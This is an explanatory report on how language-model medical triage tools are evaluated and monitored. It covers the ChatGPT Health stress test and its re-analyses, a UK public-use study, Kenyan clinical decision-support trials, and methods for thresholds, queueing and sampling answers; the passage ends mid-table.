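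Pooling gets more out of small groups by combining each group's result with the overall result. A simple version is

$$\text{pooled accuracy} = \frac{x + k\mu}{n + k}$$

where $x$ is the number of right answers among the group's $n$ cases, $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, and $k$ sets how many cases the overall accuracy counts for. The evaluator estimates $k$ from how much the groups differ beyond what chance would produce. If they hardly differ, $k$ is large and every estimate moves close to the average.

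Suppose the overall accuracy is 90% and $k$ is 50. A group with 12 right answers out of 20 and a group with 300 out of 500 both have a raw accuracy of 60%. Pooling raises the small group's accuracy to 81% but the large group's only to 63%, because 500 cases outweigh the overall average. Pooling therefore prevents a few unlucky cases from causing an alarm while still showing a problem supported by many cases.

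The same adjustment can hide a real problem in a small group. If the hospital required 80% accuracy, the group of 20 would pass on its pooled estimate, although its own results are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 36%. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which groups to investigate first, but the hospital should use a group's own results to decide whether the model can answer that group's messages on its own. Until it has enough results, a nurse can answer the messages while the hospital records what the model would have answered. At 300 messages a day, a group that sends 1% of them would supply 140 cases in about seven weeks.

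## A stress test of a consumer triage product and its re-analysis

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that gives health guidance to the public. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing whether it would tell people with an emergency to go to hospital. They reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from a very small group of cases. In July, a re-analysis examined whether the product had assessed the patients wrongly or had put too little weight on missing an emergency. A hospital needs to know which, because it can change a weighting with a sentence in the prompt but can't add clinical judgement that way.

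### Sixty vignettes in sixteen versions

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two vignettes for each of 30 clinical scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They put each of the 60 vignettes to the product 16 times, for a total of 960 answers, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care.

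The prompt required a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). The product had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. Half of the vignettes were clear cases, for which they accepted only one letter, and half were edge cases, for which they accepted two adjacent letters. The table shows the results for the clear cases.

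| Right level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely quoted 35% and 48% are therefore success rates, and the failure rates were 65% for non-urgent cases and 52% for emergencies. The abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, is easy to misread because it gives the success rates right after the words "most dangerous failures". TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026) mistakenly reported them as failure rates. Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, correctly treated the 35% as accuracy.

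The product's stated confidence was little help in finding errors. It averaged 79.3% on correct answers and 76.1% on wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues call it uninformative because it didn't predict which of the 16 answers to the same vignette were right. But a hospital would apply a confidence threshold across different patients, so the overall 3.2-point difference is more relevant. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6, which is still poor.

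### Two diagnoses behind the 52%

The supplement confirms that the 64 emergency answers come from only four vignettes. These describe two patients, one having an asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 |
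| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The 16 versions of each vignette are near-copies, and the details that vary mostly didn't change the answer, so the 64 answers are not independent. If they were, the 95% interval around the 52% would run from about 39% to 64%. An interval that treats the four vignettes as the sample runs from 0% to 100%. The 52% is roughly the midpoint between 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA, and another pair of diagnoses could have given almost any figure.

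In response to peer reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The product got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate to 33 in 192, or 17%. The new rate is no better an estimate of under-triage in actual use, because the researchers chose the mix of textbook and less obvious emergencies.

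The results for single vignettes are more solid. The asthma patient with test results had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient's peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) had fallen to 320 from a personal best of 520, and carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly high. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this impending respiratory failure. The product told this patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 versions, so it clearly had a problem with this case.

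### Friends who play down the symptoms

In half of the versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. On edge cases, this raised the share of answers that differed from the product's baseline answer from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). These raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio, from a model that compares answers within the same scenario, is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

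It is less clear that such remarks make the advice less urgent, although NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reported a significant shift in that direction. Only 21 of the 40 changed answers were less urgent, about what chance would produce, and eight of the 40 changed without any such remark. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers fell below the lowest level the physicians accepted. On clear cases that needed care within two days or immediately, under-triage was slightly rarer with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. The remarks made borderline advice less stable, but there is no evidence here that they caused the product to miss emergencies.

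### The reviewers' objections and OpenAI's reply

One peer reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes resemble what consumers write, and pointed out that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another objected to requiring the product to answer with a letter and to the small number of emergency vignettes, and argued that if the variations barely affect the answers, the researchers had not really tested the product 960 times. After seeing the textbook cases, the second reviewer thought the product handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested.

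In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues described the study as a stress test and listed the forced letter as a limitation. They also argued that complete, well-organised vignettes are the easiest case, so the 52% is probably a lower bound on real errors. That doesn't follow, because real patients can answer questions, which the prompt told the product not to ask, and a service whose users had more textbook emergencies would have a lower error rate.

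An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse. The first point is a fair criticism of the 52%, but it doesn't explain why the product gave the asthma patient that advice. The second means that any result stays current only for a limited time. In July, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). People may therefore now be using something quite different from the version the researchers tested in January. The researchers plan to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

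### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the vignettes to separate two possible causes of a missed emergency. A model may underestimate the probability that the patient needs emergency care, or it may estimate the probability reasonably and still not refer the patient. They tested GPT-5-mini (the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used), GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash. Each ran at three levels of reasoning, giving 18 configurations. The procedure had four steps.

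1. Ask the model for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a separate conversation, ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.
3. Find the probability at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and convert it into a cost ratio.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with a cost ratio stated in the prompt. The seven ratios ran from 1:100, where an unnecessary visit is a hundred times as bad as a missed emergency, to 100:1.

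The third step reverses the threshold formula from the theory section. A logistic curve describes how the chance of a "yes" rises with the model's probability $p$:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bp)}}$$

The curve crosses 50% at $p^* = -a/b$, and the implied cost ratio is $(1-p^*)/p^*$. A model that switches at 20% behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. This single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions, depending on the configuration and the stated ratio.

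A hospital can't judge a model's safety from its implied ratio alone, because the ratio describes the model's behaviour relative to its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives every real emergency a probability of 20% and refers patients only above 25%. Its implied ratio is three to one, which looks cautious, yet it sends none of the emergencies to hospital.

When no ratio was stated, the 18 configurations had implied ratios that reflected moderate to strong caution about missing emergencies. ChatGPT Health seemed weighted toward avoiding false alarms instead, since it caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The other model families in Yamin and colleagues' main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

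### Good rankings on few emergencies

The models ranked the patients well. The four models shown with high reasoning had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on 576 cases, which excluded those where the physicians accepted either C or D. Yamin and colleagues conclude that differences in performance are due mostly to the models' priorities rather than their diagnostic ability.

The 64 emergencies among those 576 cases all come from the same four vignettes. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore shows only that a model ranked one asthma patient and one DKA patient above nearly everyone else, and this is a narrow test of diagnostic ability. A second analysis of 1,248 cases, including the textbook emergencies and the C-or-D cases, found an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94. Its 640 emergencies come from 40 vignettes, a much broader sample. But the physicians would have accepted a wait of a day or two in 448 of the 640, and the analysis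 counts such a wait as a missed emergency.

Stating a ratio in the prompt usually changed the decisions in the intended direction. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the ratio closely when they could reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted their decisions. The two Claude models adjusted theirs in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but by less than the stated ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. A hospital that writes "ten to one" into its prompt therefore has to check what ratio the model's decisions actually reflect.

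When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini (with reasoning) that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This is the most encouraging result for fixing such a product with a prompt. But there were so few vignettes that a change on one or two of them could produce a gain of that size. On the larger set, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

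### Poor calibration and fitted thresholds

Most of the models were poorly calibrated, but Yamin and colleagues could still find the threshold for each model that gave the lowest total loss on cases physicians had already reviewed.

Suppose a model gives real emergencies a probability of 8% to 12% and everyone else less than 5%. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 9%, which misses some of the emergencies. A threshold of 6% catches them all without a false alarm. The hospital can apply the 6% itself, or convert it into a ratio (0.94/0.06) and tell the model that a missed emergency is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Applying the threshold outside the model seems safer, because it doesn't depend on how closely the model follows the instruction.

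The fitted thresholds worked well on the vignettes used to choose them, but they still need to be tested on new cases, and versions of the same scenario should not be split between setting the thresholds and testing them. If 12 versions of the asthma case are used to set the threshold and the other four to test it, the test contains almost nothing new. Yamin and colleagues say that a hospital would need a "modest sample" of its own reviewed cases, but a modest sample may contain very few emergencies.

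### The same vignettes in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic version of all 60 vignettes. They didn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. They used the original prompt and a rewrite in a patient's own words, which the models answered either in free text or with a single letter. The table shows how often the models recommended going to hospital in the four emergency vignettes. Two language models classified the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they differ.

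| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

A fourth format kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, and the under-triage rate with that format was 35%. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four in the same basic versions.

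Every free-text miss was scored C. For DKA without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or a check was impossible. The classifying models had to score the main recommendation, so they recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". About 60% of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to find out or report. Such advice may be good, but only if the patient can follow it.

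Free text didn't always score worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, and narrowed their claims accordingly in the revised paper.

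The physician who checked their results also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department immediately. This is one doctor's opinion against that of three who worked from guidelines, but it is somewhat persuasive for the symptoms-only vignette, which kept the D label even though it left out the blood and breathing measurements. Without that vignette, the product's under-triage rate would be 18 in 48, or 38%. The product's under-triage of the vignette with test results is harder to excuse, because the six other models sent that patient to hospital every time when given the original prompt.

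### Where the information gets lost

A separate experiment examined where triage goes wrong inside three small open models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether a vignette was a possible emergency. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 while the model was reading the case. Just before a multiple-choice answer, the AUROC fell to 0.87 for one model, 0.84 for another and 0.53 for the third. Information about urgency seemed to be present during reading but less available when the models chose an answer.

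This is weak evidence about ChatGPT Health, partly because the models were small. The signal also faded about as much before a free-text answer, so the fading alone can't explain why the two formats gave different results. Each classifier was trained on 59 vignettes and tested on the remaining one. The 59 included the same scenario with or without test results, so the classifier may have partly detected the scenario instead of the urgency. When the researchers altered the internal features linked to the answer format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

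### Poor judgement or the wrong trade-off

Ramaswamy and colleagues think the product lacked clinical judgement. It recognised emergencies with classic signs but failed on those where the danger lay in how the illness would develop. Its explanations noted the asthma patient's warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It also identified early or mild DKA, which is always an emergency, but advised some of those patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

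Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the under-triage to an unstated preference against sending people to hospital. The product's explanations are compatible with that view, but also with the view that it underestimates risk. When a response includes "this could get worse" but recommends waiting, the product may have underestimated the risk, or it may have estimated it correctly and treated it as acceptable.

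A wrong trade-off can't be the whole explanation, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. If the product had applied one bad threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities, it would have caught as many emergencies as those probabilities allow at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught fewer, although the gap was much smaller on the larger set of cases. The product also sent 65% of stay-at-home cases to a doctor, which is hard to explain by a reluctance to use medical resources. The re-analysis doesn't address those errors, because it counts any answer other than the emergency department as correct for these patients.

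Nobody can now settle the question directly, because the January product is no longer publicly accessible and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce it, and they compared its choices among four letters with yes-or-no answers from GPT-5-mini. The retest suggests that such a change of format can matter a great deal. Three of the four authors have affiliations with Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which is a reason to look closely at a conclusion that favours OpenAI's model, though they have published their code and data for others to check.

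*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) gives a third explanation, that models know enough to ask for a missing fact but their training includes no objective for doing so. The original test can't assess this because the product was instructed not to ask. On the present evidence, GPT-5-mini probably could tell that these patients were at risk, and much of the failure arose between that assessment and the final answer letter. It is still unknown how much of this was due to the trade-off, the answer format or the product's instructions.

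### What a deployer could do with these results

The Mount Sinai test would justify not using the January version for unsupervised triage. Repeated failure on one realistic asthma patient is enough, because the deployer has to show that the product is safe. A hospital using a similar tool could also send every message about worsening breathing to a nurse and add slowly developing emergencies to its own tests. It could not use the 52% to predict how many emergencies the tool would miss. The 128 correct answers would not justify letting the tool handle strokes alone, since they cover only four scenarios.

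The re-analysis would justify stating a cost ratio in the prompt, testing several ratios and fitting a threshold to local cases, as long as a nurse still makes the decision. Before relying on the threshold without a nurse, the hospital would need to test it on new cases that include many different emergencies. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 5% of emergencies, the hospital would need about 60 different ones without a miss. Testing 16 versions of each of four vignettes would not count as testing 64 different emergencies.

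Given Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest, a deployer has grounds to reject a score obtained in a format that its patients won't use. If the service will let the model ask questions, the test should too, with the patients' answers scripted in advance so that every model gets the same information. A consumer app also has no hospital to set the cost ratio for its users. Yamin and colleagues suggest that such a system should ask about priorities or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. For someone with chest pain at home, the default seems the better choice.

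## Trials and records from real use

Most of the tests described so far give the model a written case and grade its reply. In real use, a patient decides what to mention, and the patient or a nurse decides whether to act on the answer. Measuring those decisions requires real people, and it takes time because patients, staff and models all change after launch.

### Members of the public asking for advice

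In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

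The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343), Command R+ (314) or a control group (301). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
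|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Users often gave the models too little information and made poor use of the models' suggestions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

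The gap between the models alone and people using them may look larger than it is for naming conditions, because participants named only 1.33 conditions on average and a model that lists more has more chances to include a right one. The gap was smaller for the level of care, where participants and models each chose a single answer. The models alone were right only 56% of the time, even with all the facts, and people using them were right about 43% of the time.

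Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A nurse would probably have asked the first person about that.

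Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were only weakly related to those of real people.

The participants weren't ill and took part between August and October 2024. All three models are now about two years old and several generations behind the current ones. A newer model may ask better questions, but a hospital would need to test it with people to find out.

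### Confident wording and supporting citations

One of Bean and colleagues' participants justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how such an impression forms. They showed 301 US adults questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

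In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models' internal confidence scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second, 179 people read explanations of three different lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. The wording changed how much people trusted an answer, and longer explanations raised trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

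People therefore became more selective in their trust, but the experiment measured only what they believed about general-knowledge and exam questions, so it doesn't show what they would do about chest pain. If a model's internal confidence score is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, matching the wording to the score will make people trust both equally.

Clinicians often see sources instead of a confidence rating. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

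| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the citations was sensible on average, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported the answer and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians resisted wrong answers much less often when a source seemed to support the answer. The comparison wasn't randomised, so physicians who were already persuaded by an answer may have judged its citations generously. The 35% also comes from only 23 decisions.

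A hospital whose nurses check a model's drafts needs to know how often the nurses will miss an error. In this experiment, physicians who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer gave up their own in 17 of 48 cases. Nurses who read the draft without first forming their own view might do worse.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's three grades of response. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician can choose whether to open the response. Red means a safety-critical concern, which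 the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still disregard.

Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 patient visits with 106 clinicians, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the published figures, about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%.

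The raters judged care from the clinicians' notes, and the tool led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 21.5%, perhaps because clinicians using the tool had already revised their notes to satisfy a similar model.

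Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients who had seen a clinician with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

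The tool had little effect until Penda actively managed its use. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

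### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) examined whether better notes led to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient belonged to decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

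Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably changed because the share of patients whose clinicians had the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. Neither result shows a clear benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

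The notes did improve, as in the earlier study, with higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284. The effect may have been small partly because clinicians didn't always follow good advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

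The Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### The reviewer's time and attention

None of these studies tested a model that answers some patients and passes the rest to a nurse. The Kenyan results still show how much such an arrangement depends on the person receiving the cases. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. At Penda's 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about 57 hours of clinicians' time daily. In the randomised trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so it is uncertain how much time the tool adds, if any.

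Penda also had to limit alerts to what clinicians could handle. In early testing, the tool issued many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold to reduce them. Some clinicians in the study still complained of too many alerts.

For a hospital that defers messages, the waiting time can rise much faster than the number of messages. Suppose one nurse needs six minutes per message on average, and messages arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before she opens a message is

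$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 6 \text{ minutes}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of her time that the messages fill. At 80%, the wait is 24 minutes. At 95%, it is almost two hours. A stricter confidence threshold that sends her 19% more messages would cause that change, and a patient with an emergency could be in the queue. The hospital should therefore sort deferred messages by urgency and record how long each one waits.

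Attention is harder to measure than time. A nurse who has approved 99 good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. The hospital can measure her attention by adding a few drafts with known errors to her queue, blocking them from reaching patients, and counting how many she catches.

### Why a threshold goes out of date

A threshold fits one model, one population and one way of recording cases, and any of these can change. If a provider updates the model, answers scored at 90% may not be right as often as before. Salem and colleagues saw the error rate nearly triple when only the prompt changed. AI Consult works with any general model, which Korom and colleagues consider an advantage. But Penda adjusted its alerts by giving GPT-4o written examples of red, yellow and green cases, and another model might classify cases differently.

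The patients can change while the model stays the same. Suppose emergencies rise from 5% to 10% of messages during a bad winter, and each kind of case looks the same as before. A patient whose true probability of an emergency was $p$ now has a probability $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.10/0.90}{0.05/0.95}$$

A patient whose probability was 4% now has a probability of about 8%. In the theory section's example, the model was allowed to tell patients to wait if their probability was below 5%. It would still give this patient a score of 4% and tell her to wait, even though a nurse should now see her message.

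Staff also adapt to the tool. During the Kenyan study, among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first check of at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%. Fewer alerts could mean better care or a less sensitive model. Penda could tell the difference because it ran the tool in "shadow mode" for the other clinicians, recording the alerts without showing them, and their rate stayed at 45% to 50%. The clinicians who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid triggering them.

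Records sometimes lose a field partway through a study. The field for the patient's main complaint was missing from this study's data from 10 April 2025, so the researchers had to drop their ratings of history-taking from that date. A triage model that relied on such a field could suddenly become less accurate, even if the model and the patients hadn't changed.

### Checking a random sample of answers

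A nurse who handles the messages a model defers never sees the errors it made with confidence. In the theory section's example, the model answered 750 of 1,000 messages and got 80 wrong, and would have got 120 of the other 250 wrong. Suppose an update makes the model confident about 50 of those 120 errors and doubtful about 50 messages it had answered correctly, so that it still answers 750. The number of patients who get a wrong answer rises from 80 to 130, but the model may seem to her to have improved, because it would have got only 70 of her 250 messages wrong instead of 120.

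The Kenyan study shows how much a review of flagged cases can miss. The physicians rated a random sample of visits, so Korom and colleagues could calculate error rates for each colour of the tool's final response.

| Final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked the visits in the right order, but the raters still found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green response for treatment. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

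Incident reports can't replace reviewing a sample of visits, because they cover harm and near misses and so would miss most errors. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports in ten weeks, in a study where raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

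A hospital could randomly select ten of the model's answers each day and have a nurse assess the original messages without seeing them. Hiding the answers matters because physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often deferred to wrong ones. After 30 days, the hospital would have 300 checked answers. If the true error rate is 1%, it should expect about three errors, and it could investigate whenever it finds eight or more.

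| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 answers | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | about 1% |
| 2% | 6 | about 25% |
| 5% | 15 | about 98% |

This check would almost certainly catch a jump to 5% within a month, but it would usually miss a doubling to 2%. After a known update, the hospital shouldn't wait a month. It could check 50 answers a day for six days, or run the new version in shadow mode and fit a new threshold before any patient gets its answers.

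The hospital can also oversample the answers that would do most harm if they were wrong. If one answer in five tells the patient to wait, a simple random sample of ten will contain only about two of them. The hospital could instead check five of these answers and five others each day, then weight the two error rates by 20% and 80% to estimate the overall rate. Changes in measures that take less work to collect, such as the share of messages the model answers and the spread of its confidence scores, can prompt an earlier check, but they don't show whether the answers have got worse.

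### Slow results and rare harms

Evidence from real use is slow to appear. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. PATH (2025) announced the Kenyan trial in March 2025, and the results appeared in the summer of 2026. By then GPT-4o, the model in both studies, was no longer a leading model. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Findings about people's behavior, such as what patients leave out and which alerts clinicians ignore, may stay relevant longer than the accuracy figures, though a model that asks more questions could change that behavior too.

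Trials are also too small to measure rare events, including rare benefits. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial with about 200 treatment failures of all kinds can't show how often such cases occur.

The same applies to deaths and hospital admissions. In the trial, 14 patients whose clinicians had the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 of the other patients. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference would require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

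Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. Even if they were right every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4,693, or about one serious harm in 1,600 patients. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean serious harm to about 250 patients.

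## How regulators, hospitals and developers decide which uses to permit

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm, so anyone who permits a use of a language model does so on incomplete evidence. How much evidence they should demand depends on what the model may do and who checks its work.

### Four levels of autonomy

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) divides medical uses into four levels of autonomy and lists the evidence each one needs. Each level also has the problems of the levels below it.

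| Level | What the model may do | Example | Main evidence |
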